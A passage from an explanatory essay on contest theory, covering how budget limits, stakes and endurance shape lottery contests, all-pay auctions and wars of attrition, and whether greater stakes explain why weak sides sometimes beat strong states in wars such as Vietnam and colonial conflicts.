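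Poverty might also raise the stake, if a given sum of money matters more to someone who has little. Baik and colleagues looked for this effect by varying only the budget. Groups of three students competed in 25 rounds of a lottery contest for a prize of 180 tokens. Each student had a budget of 90, 180 or 540 tokens per round and could keep whatever they did not bid. In theory, a player who does not mind risk bids 40 with all three budgets. On average, students bid 46 with the small budget, 70 with the medium one and 46 with the large one.

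Bids may have risen from 46 to 70 because a larger budget leaves more room for extravagant bids. Baik and colleagues suggest that they fell back to 46 because players with 540 tokens cared less about winning another 180. To check, they gave some players the medium budget plus a fixed payment that they could not use for bids. These players bid less than others with the medium budget and about as much as those with the large one. This is good evidence that wealth reduces the desire to win, but all three players in a group had the same budget, so the experiment never matched a rich player against a poor one.

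### A hard limit on spending

Hirshleifer's poor side could run out of resources because it had put everything into fighting. A side may also reach its limit long before it has spent as much as its stake would justify. In the earlier lottery contest, the weaker side had a stake of 300 and the stronger side, which was three times as able, had a stake of 100. The weaker side spent 75, the stronger side spent 25, and each had an even chance of winning.

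Now suppose the weaker side can raise only 30. It spends all of it. If the stronger side spends x, it holds 3x tickets to its rival's 30, so its expected gain is

100 × 3x / (3x + 30) − x.

The stronger side's expected gain is highest when (3x + 30)² = 9,000, which gives x = 21.6. The weaker side's chance of winning falls from 50% to 30/94.9, or about 32%. The stronger side spends less than before and wins more often, and its expected gain rises from 25 to about 47.

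At this point another dollar would increase the weaker side's expected winnings by about $2.16, but it has no more to spend. A larger stake would increase that return but wouldn't provide the money. The weaker side reaches its spending limit of 30 once its stake is about 139, so it has the same 32% chance of winning whether it values the prize at 139, 300 or 3,000.

Once its budget limits what it can spend, the weaker side's chance of winning is the square root of the ratio of its budget to 300, where 300 is the stronger side's stake multiplied by its advantage in ability. The weaker side needs four times the money to double its chance, because the stronger side spends more against a better-funded opponent. Halving the stronger side's advantage in ability would help the weaker side as much as doubling its budget.

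If both sides spend everything they have, the difference in their stakes no longer affects the outcome. With 15 each to spend, both would spend it all, and the weaker side would win 25% of the time, just as it would if the stakes were equal. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* apply the same reasoning to two nations that fight over an outside prize instead of their own output. Suppose the nations are equally able and have resources of 120 and 80. If the prize is worth 200 to each, both spend 50 and have an even chance. At 320, the poorer nation spends all it has. At 500, the richer one does too, and the poorer nation's chance is 40%, its share of their combined resources. When both sides care enough about the outcome to spend everything, resources decide it and the paradox disappears.

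### Limits in an all-pay auction

In the lottery contest, the weaker side had a 32% chance of winning despite its small budget, because luck helped decide the outcome. Without luck, the same budget leaves it almost no chance. *All-Pay Contests with Constraints* (Pastine and Pastine, 2011) points out that a side's reach cannot exceed the highest performance it can deliver, however much it has at stake.

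With a stake of 300, the weaker side's reach was 100, the same as its rival's. If it can spend only 30, and still needs three units of effort for each unit of performance, its reach falls to 10. The stronger side can then win for certain by performing slightly above 10, so it expects to gain about 90. Pastine and Pastine prove that a weaker side in this position can expect to gain nothing. It stays out nine times in ten and wins about one contest in 200.

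Caring more makes the weaker side less likely to win. If its stake were 3,000 instead of 300, it would still spend 1.5 on average but would win only one contest in 2,000. With so much to gain, it would exploit even a small chance that the stronger side would slacken, so the stronger side has to slacken less often. The stronger side performs at about 10, the weaker side's maximum, 90% of the time when the weaker side's stake is 300 and 99% of the time when it is 3,000.

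A limit that applies to both sides works differently. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale consider two equally able lobbyists who value a political favour differently. If it is worth 300 to one and 100 to the other, the one with more at stake wins 83% of the time without a limit. If the law caps each lobbyist's spending at an amount below 50, both spend the maximum and each wins half the time. The lobbyist with more at stake would pay more if the law allowed it. The cap can also raise total spending, which averages 66.7 without a limit but is 90 with a limit of 45, because the lobbyist with less at stake no longer expects to be outbid.

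When both sides face the same spending limit, the more able side can still perform better. If the side with more at stake is also the less able one, the limit removes the benefit of its extra motivation but leaves its disadvantage in ability. Similarly, Pastine and Pastine argue that a limit on campaign spending always benefits an incumbent who starts with an advantage over the challenger.

### Turning will into means

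A higher stake raises a side's effort only as far as the side can find the means to act on it. Suppose that in the lottery contest the weaker side has $30 of its own and can borrow more at a cost of $1.50 for each dollar. The first extra dollar is worth $2.16 to it, so it borrows. It borrows $18 and spends $48 in total, while its rival spends $24. The weaker side's chance of winning rises from 32% to 40%. It would not borrow at all if each dollar cost more than $2.16.

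The weaker side has spent 48, but borrowing brings its total cost to 57. Che and Gale (1997) note in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* that when contestants must borrow, their total spending may understate the cost of the contest.

Some of the highest stakes are among the hardest to borrow against, because lenders care about whether they will be repaid, not how badly the borrower wants to win. A company that expects to profit from a patent can offer lenders a share of the profits. A small state may value its independence above everything else, but it can repay a loan only from what its people produce.

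A government can also tax or conscript its citizens, but it then relies on their will as well as its own, and it cannot take more than they have. In Hirshleifer's model, the side with 20 units had mobilized completely, and the other side still fought with more than twice as much. Allies can provide more resources, but how much they contribute depends on their own stakes. An ally that would lose little from the weaker side's defeat has no selfish reason to send more just because the weaker side is desperate.

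Building capacity also takes time. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) divide spending on lobbying and lawsuits into long-term investments, such as think tanks, buildings and permanent staff, and running costs, such as hiring lawyers for a particular case. A side whose stakes suddenly rise can hire more lawyers within weeks, but it may need years to build an organisation. Similarly, a state can call up recruits much faster than it can train officers or build shipyards. Some inputs may be unavailable at any price if the only suppliers refuse to sell, as can happen with advanced computer chips under export controls.

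## In a contest of endurance, does the side with more at stake hold out longer?

In the contests so far, each side chose its effort at the start, but in a war of attrition it can reconsider at any moment whether to keep up the effort. The theory allows several outcomes. The side with more at stake may hold out longer, but in a standard solution it usually quits first.

### Stakes and running costs

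Suppose a mainland company and an island company run ferries on the same route, which has enough passengers for only one of them. While both run boats, each loses $10 million a month. Having the route to itself is worth $100 million to the mainland company, which could use its boats elsewhere, and $300 million to the island company, which has no other business.

If a company's stake is v and its running cost is c, then v/c is the longest it could fight and still break even if it then won. This ratio is 10 months for the mainland company and 30 for the island company, and it resembles reach in an all-pay auction. Myatt (2005) points out in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* that here too, only the ratio matters to a player.

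The obvious prediction is that the company with the higher ratio will outlast the other, which will foresee this and leave at once. The biologist Geoff Parker proposed this rule for animal contests in 1974. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) traces the war of attrition, in which two animals display or fight until one retreats, to a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price.

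Ability affects such a contest through the running costs. If the island company had worse boats and lost $30 million a month, each company's stake would equal 10 months of its losses, and the island company's larger stake would only just make up for its weakness. By Parker's rule, a weaker side outlasts a stronger one if its stake is larger by a greater factor than its costs are, much like the threshold in a lottery contest.

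### Why the side that cares more may quit first

If the two companies do fight, neither can leave on a predictable date. A company sure to leave after six months would pay for six months and then lose, so it would do better to leave at the start. Each company must therefore let chance decide when it leaves, and it is willing to do that only if staying and leaving are equally good.

Take the island company's choice over a short time dt. Staying costs it c × dt. If the mainland company quits at a rate of q per month, there is a q × dt chance that the island company will win its stake of 300 in that time. Staying and leaving are equally good when

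c = 300 × q,

so the mainland company must quit at a rate of 10/300, or about 3.3% a month. By the same reasoning, the island company must quit at a rate of 10/100, or 10% a month, to keep the mainland company indifferent. The island company quits three times as fast, so it is the first to quit three times in four, although it has three times as much at stake.

On average the fight lasts seven and a half months and costs each company $75 million. The mainland company has a 75% chance of winning $100 million, and the island company has a 25% chance of winning $300 million. Each company's expected winnings are therefore also $75 million, so its expected profit is zero.

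This happens because each company's quitting rate depends on its rival's stake, not its own. If the island company's stake rose to $600 million, it would still quit at 10% a month. The mainland company's rate would fall to 1.7%, because the island company, with more to gain, would stay in for a smaller chance that its rival quits. The island company would then quit first six times in seven. These are the only rates at which both companies would be content to leave their exit to chance, and nothing in the model implies that a higher stake weakens a company's will. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, calls a similar result strange and suggests that it may be more realistic for the player with the lower stake to drop out immediately.

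### Quitting at once

In another equilibrium, the mainland company leaves immediately while the island company plans never to leave. The reverse is also an equilibrium. If the island company is convinced that its rival will never leave, it leaves immediately despite its larger stake, because staying would cost it $10 million a month and gain it nothing. The mainland company's plan to fight forever then costs it nothing, because its rival leaves before any fighting takes place.

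Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson worked out every equilibrium of such contests when both sides know all the payoffs, in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (1988). Equilibria without randomness always exist, and under some conditions there is also a continuous range of equilibria with randomness. In the ferry example, one company may leave at the start with any probability, and if it stays, both then quit at the rates above. The island company's chance of winning can therefore be anything from zero to one, so knowing both stakes exactly doesn't help to predict the winner.

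A known limit on resources narrows down the possible outcomes, but it favours the side that can last longer rather than the side that cares more. Suppose everybody knows that the island company will run out of money after five months and that the mainland company can last for years. The mainland company would pay $50 million to win $100 million, so it will wait. The island company can only lose by staying, however much it has at stake, so it does best to leave on the first day.

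Biologists met the same problem in animals that settle disputes by a visible difference, such as which arrived first. "Fight if you are the owner, retreat if you are the intruder" can be a stable rule, and so can its opposite. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, note that either rule is stable only if animals would do enough damage when they did fight. If every animal follows the rule, there are no fights to test this. But if animals occasionally mistake their roles, fights do break out, and this can leave only the commonsense rule stable. Peter Hammerstein and Parker established in 1982 that withdrawal by the contestant with the lower ratio of stake to cost remains stable when animals make such mistakes. Their result applies to contests in which the animals can tell which of them has more to gain.

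### Private information does not settle it

Often neither side knows how much the other has at stake. Suppose each company knows its own stake but believes its rival's is drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of $200 million, in which small stakes are common and very large ones are rare. A company that stays in then appears to have a high stake, because one with a low stake would probably have left.

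In one equilibrium, the company with more at stake always wins, as intuition suggests. Each company is willing to hold out for a time proportional to the square of its stake, so the mainland company leaves after two and a half months, while the island company would have stayed for twenty-two and a half.

But there are other pairs of strategies in which each company does the best it can, given how the other behaves. One company can stay four times as long at every stake, provided that the other stays only a quarter as long. If the mainland company is the one that stays longer, it will stay for ten months with a stake of 100, while the island company will leave after less than six months with a stake of 300.

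Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, proved that such contests have a continuous range of equilibria, even when both sides' stakes come from the same distribution. Any visible difference, even one unrelated to stakes, can determine who takes the aggressive role. They suggest this might explain pecking orders in animals, in which one class almost always wins but occasionally faces a serious challenge.

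More recently, Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, showed that which part of the two sides' behavior is left undetermined depends on the distribution of stakes. In some cases, as with the ferry companies, it is how aggressive each side is relative to the other, and in others it is how often one side gives up at the start. So uncertainty about a rival's stake, however realistic, doesn't ensure that the side that cares more will hold out longer.

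### A rival that might never quit

The answer is clearer if there is a small chance that a side will never quit. Nalebuff and Riley imagine a contest between animals that sometimes become enraged and fight to the death. If each animal has the same small chance of doing this and their stakes come from the same distribution, only one equilibrium remains, in which the animal with the higher stake holds out longer.

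A side can also have good reasons never to quit. *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models two firms that share a market, where the hidden difference is in running costs rather than stakes. Each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's, and the longer the rival stays, the more the firm suspects that the rival's costs are low. A ferry company with low enough costs could make money even with both companies on the route, so it would never need to leave. Nalebuff and Riley report that the possibility of both firms being profitable in this way leaves a single equilibrium.

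In *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1986) model a contest in which both sides know the payoffs, but each might follow a specified irrational pattern of waiting. Depending on the patterns, there may be only one equilibrium, in which the weaker player gives in immediately. A player can be weaker because it is more impatient, for example, but not because it has fewer resources.

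Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, consider two people dividing a sum of money. Each might be an obstinate type who always insists on a fixed share, and an ordinary bargainer can pretend to be one. In effect they fight a war of attrition, which has only one equilibrium. A bargainer is stronger if they are more likely to be obstinate, face a more impatient opponent, or demand less.

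Levin's version allows for different stakes, so it applies to the ferries. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of being obstinate. In equilibrium, the latest moment at which an ordinary company would quit must be the same for both. If that moment came earlier for the mainland company, the island company would then be certain that its rival was obstinate and would leave at once, unless it was obstinate too. An ordinary mainland company that expected this would not leave just beforehand, so it could not have been quitting at the steady rate that keeps its rival indifferent between staying and leaving.

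The island company quits at a rate of 10% a month, so if it is still there after 46 months, it must be obstinate. The mainland company quits at 3.3% a month, so it would have to stay for 138 months to show the same thing. The two dates can coincide only if the mainland company often leaves at the very start, which makes its staying strong evidence of obstinacy. By Levin's formula, the chance that it leaves immediately is 95%, or 99% if each side has a 0.1% chance of being obstinate. The quitting rates that worked against the island company now help it, because staying is stronger evidence of obstinacy when a company would normally leave quickly.

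Overall, the island company wins about 97% of the time. But in the few contests where the mainland company does not leave at once, the old rates apply, and the island company quits first about three times in four. Someone who studied only those contests would conclude that having more at stake is a handicap. Histories of wars could mislead in the same way if they leave out disputes where one side gave in before any fighting.

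The result also depends on the two companies being about equally likely to be obstinate. If the island company has a 1% chance of being obstinate, a chance of about 22% for the mainland company cancels out the difference in stakes. If that chance rises to 50%, the island company leaves at once 92% of the time. A reputation for stubbornness can outweigh a stake three times as large, but it has to be much stronger than the rival's.

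### Perceived stakes and real ones

Myatt also singles out an equilibrium without obstinate rivals, by changing the contest in one of two ways. In the first, the contest has a time limit, after which chance decides the winner. In the second, the winner pays part of the cost of the extra time it was prepared to fight, which makes an empty threat to fight for ever expensive. If the winner pays 1% of that cost, and both companies know the stakes, Myatt's equations imply that the mainland company leaves at once 96% of the time. If the winner pays all of it, the contest is an ordinary all-pay auction, in which the mainland company would stay out two-thirds of the time.

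Myatt mainly studies contests in which stakes are private and each side has a different reputation for caring. Suppose the mainland company's stake is drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 100, and the island company's from one with an average of 300, but the mainland company's actual stake is 400 and the island company's is only 50. If the chance that a company will be unable to quit is small enough, the mainland company still gives up almost immediately, because it expects the island company to hold out and the island company expects it to give in. If that chance isn't so small, the mainland company takes a little longer but still quits quickly.

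The real stakes affect the outcome only through what each side believes about them. The side with more to gain usually holds out longer when both sides recognize which one that is and neither has a much stronger reputation for never giving in. If the stakes are hidden, the side that seems to care more has the advantage, and it has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares.

Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, judges which side seems to care more by how likely each is to have extremely high stakes, rather than by their average stakes. Greater uncertainty about a side's stakes therefore tends to make it stronger. In the 2005 version, a player whose stake is lower on average but much harder to guess can count as the stronger one, because only a player with a very high stake could credibly threaten to fight for a very long time. A government that makes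 clear exactly how much an issue matters to it might weaken its position.

### A high stake or a low running cost

A side may hold out longer, or fight harder, because it loses less by doing so, not because it has more at stake. A company with a stake of 300 that loses 10 a month has the same ratio of stake to monthly loss, 30 months, as a company with a stake of 100 that loses about 3.3 a month. In a war such as Vietnam, a government that outlasts its enemy might value victory more, or casualties might do it less political harm.

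A change in costs can distinguish these. If a new harbour fee costs each company another $10 million a month, the ratio falls to 15 months for the company with the high stake but to 7.5 for the one with the low running cost. An offer of money to leave can also distinguish them, because the first company would want up to $300 million to give up a certain victory and the second only up to $100 million.

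The two explanations are harder to separate when the stake is mainly something a side could lose. Levin counts two costs of delay: the running expenses, and the interest a side forgoes by not taking the loser's payoff now. If defeat brings a loss instead of a payoff, the second cost becomes a benefit, because delay postpones the loss. Suppose the island company has nothing to gain from winning but would lose $300 million if it had to leave. At an interest rate of 1% a month, putting off that loss is worth $3 million a month. This reduces its cost of delay from $10 million a month to $7 million, so the ratio of its stake to that cost rises from 30 months to about 43.

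If defeat would cost a company $1.5 billion, each month's delay would be worth $15 million and cost $10 million. The company would stay in as long as it had money to continue, even if it had no hope of winning. Its rival would see the same behaviour as from a company that is obstinate in Abreu and Gul's sense, although this company is not. An extreme stake can therefore help a side by making it hold out longer and, if the rival suspects that the stake exists, by giving the rival a reason to give up sooner.

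## Do higher stakes explain why strong states lose wars to weak ones?

Strong states win most of their wars against weak ones. When an outside power gives up a war it could have continued, its lower stake helps explain the decision. The difference in stakes explains much less about who wins after the outside power leaves, or about why weak sides have won more often since 1900 than before.

### Strength and willingness to suffer

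The political scientist Steven Rosen set out the basic idea in his 1972 chapter "War Power and the Willingness to Suffer", arguing that a side can win by inflicting losses or by bearing them. If a strong army kills ten enemies for every soldier it loses, the weaker side can outlast it only by accepting more than ten times as many deaths. Rosen quoted Ho Chi Minh, the leader of North Vietnam, who expected to lose ten men for every American killed but thought the Americans would tire first.

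Rosen says the weaker side needs "cost-tolerance". This resembles the ratio of stake to running cost in the endurance model, but it also includes discipline, hatred of the enemy and confidence in victory. Any of these can keep an army fighting when its stake is modest.

*The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (Mueller, 1980) reports Rosen's study of 40 international wars, which found that the stronger side was still favoured, by 60 to 40, when it was less willing to suffer. So the weaker side usually lost even when it was more willing to suffer. The 40% is evidence that willingness helps, but only if weaker sides without it won less often.

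In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Andrew Mack tried to explain where the difference in willingness comes from, starting with geography. Algerian rebels could not invade France, while French troops already occupied Algeria. The war was therefore total for the Algerians and limited for the French, whose state would survive a defeat. A government in that position never mobilizes fully. In 1968, at the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, American troops there made up about 0.25% of the US population.

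A limited war also has to compete with everything else a government wants to do. Few people object if it ends quickly, but if it drags on, the government has to raise taxes or draft more young men, and the people affected start to ask what they are getting in return. In a war of survival the answer is obvious. Mack applies the same reasoning to moral outrage. The deliberate bombing of German cities in the Second World War caused little protest in Britain, while the bombing of civilian areas in Vietnam caused a great deal in the United States, and he attributes much of the difference to what each public thought was at stake.

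In the endurance model, the stake and the running cost were separate numbers. Here a lower stake raises the running cost, because a casualty does a government more political harm when voters can't see what it was for. The outside power gains less from winning, and each month of fighting therefore does it more political harm.

The weaker side can exploit this without defeating the stronger side's army. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969 that the guerrilla "wins if he does not lose". In 1954, the Vietnamese nationalist forces, known as the Vietminh, destroyed a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. The garrison held only 3% of the French troops in Indochina, and France had the means to send more, but the shock ended its willingness to fight. In Algeria, the French army broke the rebels' organization in the capital, and France eventually had 400,000 troops in the country. It still conceded independence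 a few years later, partly because the army's use of torture had turned people in France against the war.

Avoiding defeat is difficult, though, because the weaker side needs somewhere to hide and people who will give it food and information. The Sudanese army was defending its own country at Omdurman in 1898, but it met the British in open battle, and their guns destroyed it in a morning.

Mack also describes a dilemma for the stronger side. If it spreads its troops out to control territory, each detachment is easy to attack, but concentrating them leaves territory to the guerrillas. Sending more troops solves this problem but increases opposition at home, and withdrawing some to calm that opposition makes the military problem worse.

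### Vietnam

American officials also thought about stakes when they escalated the war in 1965, and they predicted that North Vietnam would give in. They wanted the Communist government in Hanoi to stop trying to take over the south and did not intend to overthrow it, so it could give in and still keep its own state. They therefore expected that at some level of losses, Hanoi would decide the south was no longer worth fighting for. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, put the chance of success by 1968 at 50%.

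Mueller estimated how much the Communists were willing to bear. The official American figure was 950,765 Communist battle deaths between 1965 and 1974, but officers had good reason to exaggerate their body counts, so Mueller reduced it to between 500,000 and 600,000. The North Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap had already admitted to half a million in 1969. The Communist side had a population of about 20 million, counting everyone in the north and its supporters in the south, so it lost 2.5% to 3% of its people in battle.

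He compared this with a data set of 100 international wars since 1816, in which hardly any participant lost as much as 2%. The table gives some of his comparisons and adds the American share, calculated from 46,498 battle deaths and a population of 194 million.

| Side | War | Battle deaths as a share of prewar population |
|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | Chaco War, 1932–35 | 5.6% |
| Germany | Second World War | 4.4% |
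| France | First World War | 3.3% |
| Vietnamese Communists | Vietnam | 2.5–3% |
| Japan | Second World War | 1.4% |
| China and North Korea together | Korean War | under 0.2% |
| United States | Vietnam | 0.02% |

In Vietnam, the Communists lost more than 100 times as large a share of their population as the Americans did, yet the Americans withdrew. Mueller concludes that the officials of 1965 had made a reasonable mistake, since almost no country in modern history had accepted such losses except in a fight for its existence. He was puzzled that the Communists accepted them for a goal he considered far from central to their state's survival.

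In a reply published with the article, the political scientist Richard Betts denied that the goal was so limited. North Vietnam saw the south as part of its own country, and he thought its commitment to unification may have been close to absolute. The United States was fighting for a principle in a region that mattered much less to it than Europe did. Betts saw this difference in stakes as the main reason the United States gave up first.

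Betts may well be right, but the disagreement shows how hard it is to avoid circular reasoning about resolve. Two careful scholars looked at the same war, and one saw a moderate stake and extraordinary endurance while the other saw an enormous stake.

Leaders' public statements don't help much in judging which side had more at stake. Ho Chi Minh said in 1966 that his side would fight for 20 years if the Americans wanted to, but Lyndon Johnson had promised a year earlier to stay in Vietnam "whatever the risk and whatever the cost". Earlier behaviour is better evidence, though it is also mixed. The Vietnamese Communists accepted a partition of the country in 1954, which suggests that they would sometimes postpone unification, but they took up arms for it again within a few years.

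Konrad Kellen came closest to observing the motives directly, using interviews with prisoners to study Communist morale for the RAND Corporation. He found that the Communists uniformly believed in their cause, firmly believed they could not lose, and deeply hated the United States. Only the belief in the cause is clearly about the stake. A soldier certain of victory has a reason to keep fighting even if the prize is modest, and some of the hatred came from the war itself. The journalist Stanley Karnow wrote that American bombing led many people who disliked Communist rule to join the resistance.

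The South Vietnamese government's losses are another problem for the theory. On Mueller's assumptions, about 10 million southerners were not on the Communist side. The government lost 220,357 soldiers before the final offensive of 1975, or about 2.2% of those 10 million people, which is not far below the Communists' share. Betts agrees that Hanoi and Saigon had comparable stakes. Both sides therefore had everything to lose and bore losses that few countries have ever borne, but only one of them won.

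The difference in stakes can therefore explain why the Americans left, but not why Saigon fell. Betts's account of the last years suggests more ordinary reasons. South Vietnam had built an army on the American model, which depended on expensive equipment and heavy firepower. Congress cut its aid in 1974, and the army began to run out of ammunition and spare parts. The government then ordered a retreat to a shorter defensive line, and the retreat turned into a rout.

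### How often weak sides win

Vietnam is famous because its outcome was surprising, so it is weak evidence of what usually happens. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied unequal wars from 1800 to 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the ratio was about 50 to 1.

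The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars, which is a lot for sides so badly outmatched but still less than a third. The figure overstates how often weaker sides win, because it counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. It also leaves out weak states that gave in without a fight, and conquests that killed too few people to count as wars.

Weak sides have done better over time. In the study's list, they won 4 of the 32 wars that began before 1850 and 15 of the 78 that began between 1850 and 1899. Since they won nearly 30% of all the wars listed, they must have won more than 40% of those that began later.

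The weaker side on the list is also not always weak in the sense Mack had in mind. The list records the Second Opium War of 1856–60 and the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95 as defeats for the stronger side, China, which counts as stronger because of its enormous population and army. Britain and France won the Opium War because they had better ships and guns, which a measure based on headcounts misses, and not because they had more at stake in China than the Chinese did.

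### Strategy

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends mainly on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, or to stop the enemy from destroying one's own. An indirect strategy tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, including attacks on civilians.

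When both sides choose the same approach, nothing protects the weaker side from the stronger side's force. When their approaches differ, as when an army looks for battles and guerrillas avoid them, the war drags on and opposition has time to grow in the stronger side's own country. The stronger side won 76% of the wars where the approaches matched and lost 63% of those where they differed, which also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7.

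This explanation and Mack's can both be true. A guerrilla strategy prolongs the war, and the difference in stakes helps determine what happens in the extra time. Arreguín-Toft accepts that domestic opposition drove the United States out of Vietnam, but argues that such opposition matters only when victory takes longer than the public expected.

One of his three objections to Mack is that weakness is a poor guide to who cares more. Britain fought the Boer republics in 1899 because it believed its empire depended on the sea route to India around the Cape. American leaders came to believe that their credibility everywhere depended on South Vietnam. If so, the United States held back from a larger war because it feared Chinese intervention, rather than because it cared little about the result. This is a good objection to inferring stakes from power, as Mack does, but it leaves open whether stakes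 matter when they are measured properly.

He also objects that Mack can't explain why some unequal wars end quickly and others last for years. The theory does need another explanation for how the weaker side survives long enough to win, most obviously guerrilla strategy.

His remaining objection is that weak sides' success rate has risen over time. If the balance of power determines the balance of stakes, that rate should be the same in every period, as long as the balance of power is the same. But his own theory also has trouble explaining the rise. The share of wars in which the two sides' approaches differed rose from 5.9% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2% after 1950. If weak sides won 63% of those wars and 24% of the rest throughout, this change would have raised their overall success rate by about six percentage points. The actual increase was about 40 points, from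 about 12% to just over half.

His percentages for each period also imply that the two sides used different approaches in only about 22 wars over two centuries, so the 63% is based on about 14 victories. Weak sides won more than twice that many wars in which both sides used the same approach. Strategy seems to matter, but most of the weak sides' victories, and most of the increase in them, must have other causes.

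In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), a study of 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson blame strong states' defeats on the mechanization of armies after the First World War. They found that more mechanized armies were more likely to lose. Soldiers who lived off the land dealt with local people every day and learned who the insurgents were. Soldiers who travel in armoured vehicles and get their supplies from a distant base learn much less, so they are more likely to hurt the wrong people and create new enemies.

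Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. Both fought for the same government in the same war, so a difference in national stakes can't explain any difference in their results. In contest terms, Lyall and Wilson are describing a fall in ability, since an army may become better at destroying other armies while becoming worse at fighting insurgents. Mack's explanation could still be partly right, because their statistics also show that states were more likely to lose when they were foreign occupiers. But insurgents with outside support did better too, and an occupier lacks local knowledge as well as a stake in the country.

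### What the stronger side wants

The aim of a war affects whether the weaker side's willingness to suffer matters. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan distinguishes aims that a strong state can achieve by force alone from aims that require the other side to comply. A strong army can push a weaker one out of a province even if the weaker side's soldiers are willing to die there, but it can't make a population accept a new government by force alone.

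The Scholars Strategy Network profile *Patricia L. Sullivan* summarizes her 2008 study of military interventions by major powers. Interventions with aims that force alone could achieve lasted 15 months on average, and 75% succeeded. Those that depended on the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half achieved their main political objective. Her explanation is that strong states can usually judge their chances in a test of strength but often misjudge how much the other side will bear, so they enter wars they would have avoided if they had known what winning would take.

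American officials made this kind of mistake in 1965, and mistakes like it help explain a puzzle in the endurance model. If everybody knew the weaker side would hold out longer, the stronger side should never have started the war. Such long wars make more sense if the stronger side learned about its opponent's resolve by fighting.

Iraq is a useful comparison because the United States pursued both kinds of aim there. *Power play*, a University of Georgia article on Sullivan's research, cites the expulsion of Iraqi forces from Kuwait in 1991 and the overthrow of Saddam Hussein in 2003 as quick successes for force. Ending the sectarian violence that followed and building support for a new government proved much harder, even though American military power had not declined.

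A later study by Sullivan and Michael Koch covered 126 military operations by major powers since the Second World War. According to World Politics Review's *Under the Influence*, operations to overthrow a foreign government or defend an ally nearly always worked, but fewer than a third of those meant to impose a political outcome succeeded.

We would expect this pattern if the weaker side's stake matters. Resolve can't save a government whose capital has fallen, but it can keep an insurgency going for years. Still, some political aims would be hard to achieve even if nobody resisted. A foreign army that wants to create an honest police force needs capable local partners and may fail because it can't find any.

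If "often" means more than half the time, the claim that weak states often outlast strong ones is true only of modern wars in which the strong state wants something that the other side has to agree to.

### Colonial conquest and declining interest

Nineteenth-century empires are the hardest case for Mack's explanation. Colonized peoples had as much to lose in 1880 as in 1950, and their conquerors' survival was no more at stake. Yet in the earlier period the conquerors usually won. France controlled Indochina for more than 60 years with a locally based army of only 15,000, but lost the war that began there in 1946 despite sending nearly 200,000 troops.

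Mack answers that early resistance movements fought on European terms and lost before opposition could develop in Europe. The two exceptions he mentions, the Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916–22, were long and bitter and caused opposition in Britain. Later movements learned to avoid battle and to organize the population for a long war. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the difference in stakes was there all along and helped the weaker side only after resistance movements changed how they fought.

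The stronger side's interest may also have declined. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, models what happens in that case. The chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' forces instead of their ratio. In one version, if side 1 sends x1 and side 2 sends x2, then

side 1's chance = 1 / (1 + e^(x2 − x1)).

An extra unit of force helps most when the sides are about equal and very little when one is far ahead. It never adds more than 25 percentage points to a side's chance of winning, so if each unit costs 1, a side with a stake below 4 never fights.

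The model compares the two sides by their adjusted stakes, where a side's adjusted stake is its stake multiplied by its ability and divided by its cost per unit of force. Suppose an independence movement values victory at 60, and the occupier values keeping the colony at 30. The occupier's ability is 1, the movement's is 0.1, and a unit of force costs each side 1. The movement's adjusted stake is then 6 and the occupier's is 30, so the occupier is the stronger side in the model even though the movement has twice as much at stake.

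The table shows what happens if the movement's stake stays the same while the occupier gradually loses interest. Forces are measured in units of effective strength.

| Occupier's stake | Occupier's force | How often the movement attacks | Movement's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.33 | never | 3% |
| 20 | 3.17 | 9% of the time | 11% |
| 16 | 3.17 | 19% of the time | 18% |

At 30, the occupier's garrison is large enough that rebelling isn't worth the effort. The 3% is the chance that the occupier loses control through bad luck. At 20, the movement usually stays quiet but occasionally attacks with a force of 4.49, larger than the garrison. Ewerhart calls this pattern insurgency. The attacks must be unpredictable, because an occupier that knew when one was coming would send more troops.

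When the occupier's stake falls to 16, the movement attacks about twice as often, although its own stake is no higher. An occupier that values the colony less would normally reduce its garrison, and only more frequent attacks make the same garrison worth keeping. If the occupier's stake falls to 14, it does better by sometimes sending a larger force than by keeping a fixed garrison. A power that is losing interest may therefore escalate before it leaves. With the stake at 14, both sides vary their efforts unpredictably, which Ewerhart calls war.

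This would fit an empire that once expected great profits from a colony and later came to see it as a burden. It could explain why weak sides began to win more often, even if they cared no more than before. But the paper offers historical illustrations rather than data, and the model assumes that the sides can't negotiate. Testing this explanation would require estimates of what each colony was worth to its rulers at different times, made without looking at how the wars ended.

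### Outside help

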